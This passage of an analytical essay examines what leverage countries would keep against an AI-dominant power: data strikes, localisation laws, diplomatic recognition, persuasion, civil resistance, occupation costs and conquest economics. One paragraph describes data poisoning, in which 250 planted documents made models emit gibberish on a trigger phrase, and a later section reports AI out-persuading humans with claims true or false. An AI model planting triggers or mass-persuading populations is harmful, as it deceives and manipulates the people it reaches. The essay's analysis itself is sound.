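These simulations used film ratings, which are a poor guide to how much a general-purpose model needs recent conversations. They also assumed levels of participation that would be hard to reach. Thirty per cent of Netflix's users was about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*. In a smaller attempt in May 2024, some contributors to Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, deleted or defaced their answers because the company had made a deal with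 OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts.

Giving data to a competitor may work better. Vincent and Hecht found that if 20 per cent of users did so, a small rival could get at least 80 per cent of the way to the best possible performance on four tasks, including classifying images and recommending films. But a rival to a frontier AI company would also need chips and electricity, and the strategy would have to succeed before one country pulled ahead.

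People could also supply harmful data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, Anthropic and British researchers reported that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. A few people could therefore do damage that a small strike could not, but a company that detected the bad data could delete it.

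The dominant power would also have its own population to learn from. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta has begun recording its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, and that more than 1,600 of them have signed a petition against the recording.

### Measurements of the physical world

Robots and medical models need data that nobody has posted online. Factories record how machines behave, hospitals record how patients respond to treatment, and some people sell videos of their daily lives. Dias found a project that paid Egyptians $50 to make videos resembling security-camera footage. The owner of a factory or hospital can refuse access, so these data are easier to withhold than text.

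Simulation reduces this need too. In March 2025 Nvidia said it had taken 11 hours to generate simulated robot training data equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, and that adding this to real data improved its robot model's performance by 40 per cent. Nvidia was reporting on its own product, and its method still needed real data. But a dominant power could collect real data in its own factories, and its robots would produce more as they worked.

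Foreign data would be harder to replace where they concern something that exists only abroad and keeps changing. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Researchers could not tell from earlier samples how the virus was changing. In 2011, the WHO's members agreed that vaccine makers would help pay for its flu laboratories and set aside some pandemic vaccine for countries in need. Indonesia, a fairly poor country, had leverage over much richer ones, and the gains went well beyond its officials. But the agreement took four years, and the other side accepted that Indonesia had a right to withhold samples.

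### Knowing a population in order to rule it

A foreign ruler also needs to know who owns land, who can pay taxes and who is planning a revolt. *Empire and Information* (Bayly, 1997) describes how the British in India recruited networks of local spies to find out. They also took over much of an older system of runners who carried news and scribes who wrote it up. Roque (2016), reviewing the book, explains that these networks helped the British conquer the north Indian plains, but that the British struggled in Nepal and Burma because they could not get into the local networks. Mountains, jungle and capable armies presumably mattered there too.

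Even in India the British missed a great deal. Indian rulers had learned about their subjects through marriage and shared worship, ties that foreigners could not easily form. Officials who lacked good informants were prone to what Bayly calls information panics, in which they imagined secret criminal guilds and religious conspiracies. The rebellion of 1857 developed where the British lacked information, and according to Roque's summary, the telegraph enabled them to survive it.

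Phones, cameras and satellites could now supply much of what the runners and scribes did. In 2015 Blumenstock and colleagues estimated the wealth of 1.5 million people in Rwanda from their call records, after interviewing only 856 of them to learn which calling patterns went with wealth. The phone company that provided the records could have refused, but a foreign power can collect satellite images without anyone's permission. Runners had bargaining power because they could sell their news to a rival or stop carrying it. Automated collection would take that power away, and the records it produces could also help a ruler find and punish opponents.

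Digital records are less useful for judging loyalty. In August 2021, after two decades of drone flights and intercepted calls in Afghanistan, American intelligence reportedly estimated that Kabul could fall within 90 days. It fell in less than a week, largely because government forces stopped fighting. AI that could follow every conversation in a country might do better, though people who know they are being recorded hide what they think. The dominant power might therefore still want informants whom people trust, but it would need far fewer than the British did.

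### Data localisation laws

States can try to withhold their citizens' data through data localisation laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country. Some of these laws allow companies to keep a second copy abroad, so they don't stop the data from leaving. Stricter ones forbid companies to send the data abroad, but a company might still train a model on a local server and export only the model. Since 2018, American law has also allowed the authorities to demand data from American companies wherever it is stored.

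In 2018 India's central bank ordered companies to store payment data only in India, and in July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because the company had not complied. The bank lifted the ban in June 2022, after Mastercard met the requirements. The ban worked because Mastercard wanted Indian customers, so a power that could do without foreign customers would have less reason to comply with such rules.

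A smaller market may have to give up its controls on data. In July 2025 Indonesia promised to make it easier to transfer personal data to the United States, as part of a deal that reduced a threatened American tariff from 32 to 19 per cent. The US government evidently valued the data, or at least American companies' freedom to move them. But it had announced the 32 per cent tariff only that April, so even with the deal Indonesia faced a higher tariff than at the start of the year.

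## Would the dominant power need other countries to accept its rule as legitimate?

A country with no minerals, factories or useful data could still refuse to call the dominant power's rule lawful, and its people could refuse to accept it as legitimate. If the dominant power needed their acceptance, even the poorest countries would have something to bargain with.

Acceptance can come from three groups. Other states can formally recognize a government or a claim to territory as lawful. The people under the power's rule may see it as legitimate, meaning they believe they ought to obey it. The power's own citizens may approve of what it does abroad. Thomas (2013) distinguishes social legitimacy, which depends on what people believe, from legal legitimacy, which depends on lawfulness, and moral legitimacy, which depends on justice.

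Some groups can accept a ruler as legitimate while others do not. In 1954 most governments treated Algeria as part of France, but many Algerians did not, and a war of independence began that year. In January 1961 about three-quarters of voters in a French referendum backed self-determination for Algeria, which became independent eighteen months later, although France's army was still much stronger than the forces fighting it.

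### How belief saves a ruler money

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gives three reasons why people obey a rule: they fear punishment (coercion), they calculate that obeying benefits them (self-interest), or they believe the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). He notes that real societies mix all three.

Coercion takes a lot of resources because the ruler must keep watching and punishing people, who disobey when nobody is looking. It also causes resentment, which makes people less likely to comply without coercion next time. Self-interest works only while the benefits continue and nobody makes a better offer. Belief that the ruler is legitimate takes more time and resources to build, but people who hold it mostly obey without being watched.

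A hypothetical tax shows how much legitimacy could be worth to a ruler. Suppose a ruler wants $100 a year from each of 30 million people and sets a $300 fine for evasion. People who care only about money will pay if the ruler checks just over a third of them, because the expected fine is then more than the tax. If each check costs $60, the checks cost about $600 million and leave the ruler with about $2.4 billion. Now suppose 90 per cent of people think the tax is rightful and pay it without being checked. The ruler can then stop checking, forgo the tax from the other 10 per cent and keep $2.7 billion, about $300 million a year more.

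If a machine does each check for 60 cents, the checks cost about $6 million in total. The ruler keeps $2.994 billion whether or not people think the tax is rightful, so their belief that it is saves the ruler almost nothing. This assumes that each check detects any evasion and that fines provoke no further trouble. People who resist whatever the penalty would still cause losses.

Belief in a ruler's legitimacy also improves work that the ruler cannot easily supervise. Hurd quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who thought legitimacy helped organisations that need "enthusiasm, loyalty, discretion, decentralization, and careful judgment". Empires needed all of these from their interpreters and district clerks. During the transition, a dominant power might still need them from foreign engineers and technicians, since a camera can show that a mechanic is at work but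 not whether he is trying to find the fault. Under broad automation, the power would need these qualities mainly from its machines, because they would do most of the work.

Self-interest would probably become a more dependable basis for rule. A very rich power could pay a foreign population a comfortable income from a small part of its output. Hurd considers such bargains unstable because people will leave for a better offer, but a dominant power might have no rival able to make one.

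### The Baltic states

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940. It then held elections open only to approved candidates, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union. On 23 July Sumner Welles, the acting American secretary of state, condemned the takeover. The United States refused to recognise the annexation until the three countries regained independence in 1990–91, according to the University of Maryland's *United States Non-Recognition Policy*. More than fifty countries eventually did the same, writes Kuusik for the Joint Baltic American National Committee.

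The American refusal to recognize the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states cost Moscow some money and irritated it considerably. The United States froze these countries' funds, including a large amount of Latvian gold, according to The Daily Signal. Baltic diplomats kept their offices in Washington open for nearly fifty years, and official American maps never showed their countries as Soviet.

The US refusal to accept the annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not loosen Soviet control. The Soviet authorities deported well over 100,000 people from the three countries and took over their farms. Estonian World's *Eighty years since the US refusal to accept the annexation of Estonia* explains that the United States could not confront the Soviet Union there militarily because of Soviet power and the Soviet role in the war against Germany.

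Non-recognition became more useful when Soviet power weakened. The Baltic governments could say that they were restoring states that had never legally ceased to exist, which was a stronger claim than a right to secede. In a joint statement published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry on the declaration's 80th anniversary, the United States and the Baltic states credited the declaration with helping to bring about that restoration. Allies marking an anniversary are likely to overstate the declaration's effect, and the Soviet collapse clearly mattered more. But non-recognition preserved a claim that the Baltic peoples could use once their ruler was weak. If an AI-dominant power stayed strong, the peoples it ruled might never be able to use such a claim.

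### Crimea

Russian forces seized Crimea from Ukraine in February 2014. On 15 March, 13 of the 15 members of the United Nations Security Council voted to declare Russia's planned referendum there invalid, but Russia vetoed the resolution. It held the referendum the next day and annexed the peninsula on 18 March. On 27 March the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, affirmed Ukraine's borders in a non-binding resolution that passed by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

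Most of the harm to Russia came from the sanctions that accompanied the refusal. The European Union and the United States banned investment in Crimea and most trade with it. Such measures would do less harm to a largely self-sufficient power. Neither the sanctions nor the vote stopped Russia from building a bridge to Crimea or using the peninsula as a base for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. TRT World's *US open to recognising Crimea as Russian in Ukraine deal* notes that most of the world still regards the region as Ukrainian.

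Russia still wants recognition. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that American legal recognition of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian would be a key issue in peace talks (Avaz's *Britanci otkrili šta će Vitkof ponuditi Putinu*). The American plan under discussion offered "de facto" recognition. Ukrainian and American officials then agreed on a shorter plan that was worse for Moscow, but sources told The Telegraph that recognition remained part of the American strategy (*US ready to recognise Russia’s control over occupied Ukrainian territories*). A year later the talks were continuing, and American envoys were warning Moscow that a tougher Congress might send Ukraine more aid (UNITED24 Media's *Trump Envoys Tell Moscow Time Is Running Out for Ukraine Peace Deal*).

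Russia's continued effort to have its claim to Crimea recognized shows that a state may want recognition long after taking what it wanted by force, though relief from sanctions is presumably much of the reason. But the United States can recognize the claim without asking anyone in Crimea, and if it does, Ukraine will lose some of its leverage.

### Western Sahara

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast that Spain ruled until the mid-1970s. Morocco now controls nearly three-quarters of it. The Polisario Front seeks independence for the territory's people, the Sahrawis, many of whom live in refugee camps in Algeria. A 1991 ceasefire was meant to lead to a referendum on independence, but the two sides never agreed on who could vote.

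On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that two 2019 trade deals between the EU and Morocco, on farm products and fishing, could not apply to Western Sahara without the consent of the Sahrawi people. The European Commission had consulted the territory's current inhabitants, most of whom are not Sahrawi. According to the court's press release, *Western Sahara* (2024), consent need not be explicit. A court can presume it if a deal places no obligation on the people and gives them a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" in proportion to the use of their resources. If a deal meets those conditions, an objection from Polisario, the Sahrawi independence movement, is not enough to defeat it.

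The court left the farm deal in force for a year, and the EU and Morocco agreed on a new version two days before the deadline. The Council of the European Union cited the need to avoid disrupting trade. The EU promised money for water and energy in the territory and more aid to the refugee camps. Petrangeli (2025), in *EU-Morocco Trade and the Western Sahara*, calls this an attempt to "buy" implicit consent. He objects that nearly two-thirds of the territory's residents are settlers of Moroccan origin, who would get much of the benefit, and that no Sahrawi representative helps check where the money goes. Polisario has asked the EU's courts to annul the new deal too, according to EUR-Lex. In July 2026 the Commission rejected separate complaints about the deal, a decision that Africa Intelligence expected to anger European farmers (*Brussels defends agricultural deal despite Spanish petition*,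 2026).

Other governments have traded their position on Western Sahara for favours. In December 2020 the United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over the territory, and in exchange Morocco established normal relations with Israel. Spain, France and the United Kingdom have since moved towards Morocco's position, though Petrangeli says they have not formally recognised its sovereignty. He attributes the EU's caution largely to Morocco's control over migration to Europe.

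On 30 October 2026 the Security Council voted on the future of the UN mission that monitored the ceasefire in Western Sahara. An American draft would have made Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks and removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name. It won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that would have extended the mission unchanged for a year won only three votes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Sahara occidental : les projets rivaux de la Russie et des États-Unis bloqués* (2026). The mission therefore ended after 35 years without holding the referendum it was named for. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said its departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination (Pan-African News Wire's *Western Sahara* (2026)). Morocco welcomed the outcome, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western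 Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

Morocco has lost fairly little as a result. Its fishing agreement with the EU, worth about €50 million a year, lapsed in July 2023 while the court case was pending. Its farm exports kept their low tariffs throughout. The Sahrawis won a ruling that their consent mattered, but the money promised in their name was to come from the EU, and Morocco gave up no control over the territory.

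### Why a dominant power might still want acceptance

All three annexing states tried to make their rule look like the people's choice. The Soviet Union held elections in the Baltic states, Russia held a referendum in Crimea, and Morocco sent 200,000 unarmed volunteers across the border in 1975 to claim Western Sahara. They probably wouldn't have done so unless they saw some value in appearing legitimate.

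Acceptance has some practical uses. Aircraft, ships and satellites need common rules, and a government that thinks the rules are fair will usually follow them without constant inspection. Foreign companies are more willing to build in a territory if they are sure its ruler can give them lawful title to the land. A power that needed foreign officials to follow common rules, or foreign companies to build in its territory, would have a reason to seek acceptance.

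Other states also have less reason to unite against a power they regard as lawful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, grew into a world government. Countries outside the project might steal its models, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack it. The note therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. This is a strong argument for seeking acceptance early, while other countries can still interfere, but it weakens once no coalition can match the leader.

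The dominant power's own people may also care whether its rule is legitimate. Hurd cites the sociologist Max Weber's observation that people in power generally feel a need to justify it. Even if a government replaced most of its soldiers with machines, some officials would still give the orders, and they might refuse, resign or leak documents if they thought its rule abroad was wrong. Its citizens might vote it out if they still had free elections. Foreign populations could appeal to these officials and citizens, as colonial nationalists often appealed to opinion in London and Paris, but could not decide the response.

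Some leaders also want status for its own sake. China has spent decades persuading governments to stop recognizing Taiwan, although few of those governments could affect the island's security. The United States may have had a similar motive when it pressed other countries to sign the non-binding Pax Silica declaration.

### Why it might manage without

A state usually wants recognition most from countries stronger or richer than itself. Morocco and Russia both sought it from the United States, whose support can bring weapons, investment or relief from sanctions. A dominant power would have no stronger state to please. If it were the United States or China, it could also veto any Security Council resolution against it.

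A dominant power could get much of the recognition it wanted by offering something in return, since it would have more to offer than any government has today. The United States gave up little in its bargain with Morocco, because the territory belonged to someone else. A dominant power could also threaten to withdraw trade or access to its AI, as the United States used tariffs to get Indonesia's promise on data. Or it could install a friendly government and have that government consent.

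Philosophers disagree about whose consent should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* contrasts those who base international legitimacy on the consent of states with those who base it on global democracy. The UN has 193 members, so under the first view the dominant power would have to win over at most 192 other governments, many of which do not answer to voters. Under the second, it would need the support of billions of people.

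A dominant power could also borrow the EU court's test for presumed consent to justify its rule. It could give everyone it ruled a real and verifiable benefit and claim that this showed their consent. They might well be better off, but they would have lost the ability to say no. The court applied its test to a trade deal, and nothing in the ruling extends it to foreign rule.

Even if the dominant power could manage without acceptance, it might still want it, and people bargain over things they merely want. A government might get aid, a seat on a committee or a promise of self-rule in return for recognition, particularly if it asked before many others had agreed to recognize the dominant power. It is unlikely to get anything that would threaten the dominant power's control.

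### Could AI persuade people to accept foreign rule?

If a dominant power wanted people to believe in its rule, it might use AI to convince them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how persuasive AI had become, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat with an AI about something non-political.

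The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had strong incentives. Top performers in most of the groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
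| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

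In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasion by the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, and persuasion by professional canvassers raised it by 6.6.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

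The study is good evidence that AI can change opinions in a short conversation, but weak evidence that it could create lasting consent to foreign rule. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies that a government might adopt or drop. Someone whose country has lost its independence has much more at stake and may refuse to talk to the ruler's chatbot. Agreeing slightly more with a policy is also very different from believing that a foreign power has a right to be obeyed.

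But a dominant power could repeat the conversation as often as it liked. Talking to each of 30 million people for 14 minutes a month would take about 42,000 full-time canvassers, but only a small part of the power's computers. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep opinions changed or just bore people, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. The volunteers in Britain could also hear other views between the conversation and the follow-up. A ruler that controlled the news and the phone network could limit those views, which might make the change in opinion fade more slowly.

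Some people might readily accept rule without democracy. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries Forethought considers most likely to join an international AI project, only 31 per cent agreed. Those who agreed were presumably imagining a leader from their own country, though.

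Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British participants to discuss British policies, so their results bear more directly on a government persuading its own citizens than on one persuading foreigners. A dominant power might find it easier to persuade voters at home to support its rule abroad than to persuade the people it ruled there to accept it. If so, those people could rely less on the voters to restrain it.

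## How much could open resistance still cost the dominant power?

People whom chatbots have not persuaded to accept foreign rule can still inflict losses on the dominant power. They can strike, withhold taxes or ignore orders. They can disrupt things the ruler values, such as mines, shipping and data centres. Some can also fight, with weapons from rifles to nuclear missiles. Even a country with nothing to sell might win concessions this way, if the dominant power would lose less by giving in than by suppressing the resistance.

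### Refusing to cooperate

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers have no power of their own. He traced their power to six sources: authority, the number of people who help the ruler, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on people's cooperation. For example, clerks have to process taxes, and police have to be willing to arrest those who do not pay. If enough people refuse to cooperate, and keep refusing when punished, the ruler loses power. They need organisations such as unions, churches or village councils to do this, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one at a time.

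Sharp added that the effect of refusal depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how far the ruler depends on them. The strike of 1947–48 worked because the railway could not run without the strikers. Under broad automation, the ruler would hardly depend on local workers, so even a huge strike might achieve little. The ruler also would not need local police to punish the strikers.

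In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin explains that Sharp's idea of consent covers both active support and "passive acquiescence". An automated ruler would need hardly any active support, but it would still want people to stay out of its way. A crowd that blocks a mine road, as the protesters in Panama did, withdraws its acquiescence. That kind of refusal could still have some effect after strikes no longer did, provided the ruler was unwilling to use violence to clear the road.

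Refusal can also lose its force when a government replaces workers with other people rather than robots. In December 1987 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza began an uprising that included strikes, boycotts of Israeli goods and refusal to pay taxes. More than 100,000 of them worked in Israel, mainly on building sites and farms, so their absence hurt employers. During the 1990s the Israeli government closed the crossings more often in response to attacks on Israelis, and it let employers bring in a similar number of workers from Romania, Thailand and other countries. The peace researcher Johan Galtung, writing about the same conflict in 1989, thought that people a ruler doesn't depend on need allies among the people it does depend on. Under an AI-dominant power, those allies would have to be its own citizens and officials.

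### The record of civil resistance

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. All but about ten of the campaigns were major attempts to change a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth took the violent campaigns mainly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They collected the nonviolent ones from the research literature and asked experts to check the list.

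Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons why nonviolent campaigns often succeed: more people will join an unarmed movement, and a government that shoots unarmed people may lose the support of its own officials and soldiers. Where governments cracked down violently, large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Such defections occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. But when they tested whether nonviolent methods made defections more likely, they found no statistically significant effect. The evidence that nonviolence often succeeds is therefore stronger than the evidence that it succeeds by winning over soldiers.

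The comparison has several weaknesses. Governments crush some peaceful movements so early that nobody records them, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. The two researchers call this their study's major limitation. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, and take up arms where protest has failed. Nonviolent campaigns still do better after accounting for the type of government and its military strength, but researchers cannot measure everything that affects the choice of method. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots, so violence with stones and petrol bombs may have contributed to their success.

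Resistance seems less likely to succeed against foreign rule than against a home-grown dictator. In a 2011 book on their data, the same two researchers found that nonviolence had only a slight advantage in campaigns over territory, including those against occupiers. No nonviolent campaign for secession had succeeded, compared with 4 of 41 violent ones. They also acknowledged in their 2008 article that differences of language, religion and culture between resisters and their opponents may reduce the resisters' leverage. A foreign power that policed a country with machines would be very distant from the people it ruled.

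Resistance campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded outright, but since 2010 the rates have been under 34 per cent and 8 per cent. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments learning to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but more to the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Many movements now also rely on demonstrations and neglect strikes, which disrupt a government more. However, strikes would be the better choice only for people whose labour the government still needed.

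### How many soldiers an occupation takes

Military planners often assume that stabilising a country takes 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. A country of 30 million people would need 600,000, more than the active US Army. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes how James Quinlivan, a RAND Corporation analyst, used this ratio before the 2003 invasion of Iraq to estimate that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops. The United States and its allies invaded with far fewer and soon faced an insurgency.

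The ratio comes from an earlier article, Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He argued that the size of the force needed depends much more on the population than on the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect residents and stop them from supplying the guerrillas. He compared several past operations. The right-hand column applies each ratio to a country of 30 million.

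| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 residents | Equivalent for 30 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 66,000 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | 171,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 198,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 600,000 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | about 20 | 600,000 |

These figures record how many people governments used, which may be more or fewer than they needed. Quinlivan himself called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that a large force does not guarantee success. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, traced the figure of 20 per 1,000 residents to questionable assumptions. According to the U.S. Army, the two men looked at only 15 cases between them, and McGrath suggested 4.1 soldiers per 1,000 residents for police duties alone, based on American cities. The figure of 20 is therefore only a rough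 guide to the force needed for a hard occupation. By that guide, a small population gets little protection from its numbers, since occupying Greenland, with its 57,000 people, would require only about 1,140 soldiers and police.

Machines could take over some of this work sooner than the rest. In Malaya, where Britain was fighting a communist insurgency, 41,300 of the roughly 111,000 full-time personnel were special constables, many of whom guarded rubber estates and tin mines. Cameras, drones and armed robots could probably do much of that guarding, along with patrolling roads and checking identities. It is harder to judge whether an informer is lying, or to search a house without making the neighbors hostile. Robots might learn to do these tasks too under broad automation, though residents might tell them less than they would tell a person.

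Most of the police and special constables in Malaya were local men, so Britain had to keep their loyalty. A force of machines would remove that need. Quinlivan emphasised another limit, that soldiers must go home to rest and retrain. He calculated that keeping ten soldiers per 1,000 residents in a place with one million people could take a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Robots would need repairs, but they wouldn't have to go home to rest and retrain. Voters would also mind losing robots less than losing soldiers, whose deaths helped turn many Americans against the war in Vietnam.

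A dominant power might not need to control the population. The ratio of 20 applies to a ruler that wants to govern a country, tax it and keep its economy working. If the power wanted only a copper deposit, it could guard the mine, the port and the route between them, and leave the residents to look after themselves. Its costs would then depend on the length of the perimeter it had to guard and how many people were prepared to attack it.

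### Automated surveillance and armed machines

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress unrest comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition. Police buy more equipment where they expect trouble, which would distort a direct comparison of purchases and unrest, so the researchers looked at the effect of weather that usually makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in areas where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference.

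Police forces that bought more surveillance technology later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. The technology thus replaced some officers, but it still worked alongside a large and loyal force. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data cover people's actions but not their opinions, so people may have remained just as resentful.

The threat of facial recognition did not prevent a large Pride march in Budapest in 2025. In March Hungary's parliament had restricted Pride marches and allowed police to use the technology to identify attendees, who risked fines of up to about €500. On 28 June well over 100,000 people marched, probably the largest Pride the city had seen. The police later said they would not fine the participants. The government could probably have identified thousands of them, but it faced an election within a year.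 Facial recognition makes protesters easier to punish, but it does not make a government willing to punish so many voters. An occupier would not have this electoral reason for restraint.

Elsewhere the conduct of soldiers and police was decisive. Nepal's prime minister resigned in September 2025, a day after police killed 19 protesters. In Madagascar the following month, an army unit joined the demonstrators and the president fled. Iran's forces stayed loyal in January 2026 and killed thousands of people during an internet shutdown, and the government survived. It reported more than 3,000 deaths, while human rights groups gave higher figures. If robots had replaced the soldiers in Madagascar, the protesters could have won over only the people giving the orders.

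Armed machines are developing fastest in Ukraine. By most estimates, drones were causing the majority of casualties there by 2025, though people still steered most of them. That July, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots, but both armies still needed infantry to hold ground. In Gaza, Israel combined close surveillance with AI that helped select targets, and its campaign killed more than 67,000 people, according to Gaza's health ministry. Hamas still had armed men in the streets when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war. Present technology can therefore do enormous harm without ending resistance, even in a small territory. Much better machines might succeed, but nobody has tried to hold a hostile country with robots alone.

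### Disrupting what the power values

A population can do damage even if nobody needs its work. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls north-west Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half as shipping companies sent vessels around Africa. The United States bombed the Houthis for seven weeks in the spring of 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion, and then agreed to a truce in which the Houthis promised to leave American ships alone. A movement in one of the world's poorest countries had persuaded the strongest navy to stop an air campaign, but it had not achieved its stated aim of ending Israel's war in Gaza, and retaliatory strikes had killed Yemenis and damaged the country's ports and power stations.

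The Houthis could bargain because ships had to pass close to their coast and because their leaders could order the attacks to stop. Scattered saboteurs may do as much harm but have less bargaining power, since none of them can promise that the others will stop. Attackers benefit from cheap weapons. Some of the missiles the United States fired at Houthi drones cost around $2 million each, many times the price of a drone. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to damage Russian bombers at several airfields, including one over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

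An AI-dominant power could probably reverse that difference in cost by mass-producing cheap interceptors. It could also watch for preparations for attacks and repair damage quickly. Its exposure would depend largely on how much it kept abroad. A power with mines, cables and data centres in fifty countries would have many things to protect, and the people living near them would have some leverage. They would lose most of that leverage if the power moved production home or into space. The leaders of an armed movement would decide what to ask for, and they might want weapons or recognition for themselves more than schools for their neighbours.

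### Would conquest pay?

Cheaper occupation matters most if foreign territory is worth having. Norman Angell, a British journalist, claimed in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquering an industrial country could not pay, because its wealth depended on trade and credit that war would destroy. The political scientist Peter Liberman tested this claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by examining German rule in western Europe during both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr district, Japan's empire, and Soviet control of eastern Europe.

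Liberman concluded that ruthless conquerors could take a great deal from industrial societies. People in towns depend on wages, railways and food deliveries, all of which an occupier can control. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that France's payments to Germany came to more than a third of French output in 1941 and over half in 1943.

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to collect unpaid reparations. Miners, officials and railwaymen stopped cooperating, and the German government printed money to pay them while they were on strike. The occupiers brought in thousands of their own railway workers. The payments worsened Germany's already ruinous inflation, and it gave up in September. The historian Sally Marks has calculated that the occupation made a profit. The strikers delayed that profit for months and imposed real costs,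 but the occupiers could find other workers and Germany could not afford to hold out.

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, accepted much of Liberman's history but argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that leading companies in the most advanced economies had since spread production across many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of the process. Taiwan's chip factories are a current example. Skilled researchers might leave or work badly under occupation, and foreign investors would stay away. Brooks did not extend this argument to poorer countries whose wealth comes from oil or minerals.

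Broad automation would weaken Brooks's objection. If its machines could do the research and make the missing parts, a conqueror would not need the inhabitants' skill or goodwill. Most of what remained worth taking would be land, ore and energy, which the inhabitants could not withhold by emigrating or going on strike. Conquest would then be more attractive than it is today, when people's work produces most of a rich country's income.

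Suppose a country of 30 million people produces $90 billion a year, including $10 billion from minerals after mining costs. Occupying it with 600,000 soldiers at $1 million each per year, roughly what an American soldier in Afghanistan cost, would cost $600 billion a year, which no government would pay. If machines did the same job for a hundredth of the price, it would cost $6 billion, and the minerals alone would cover it. Guarding only the mines would cost even less.

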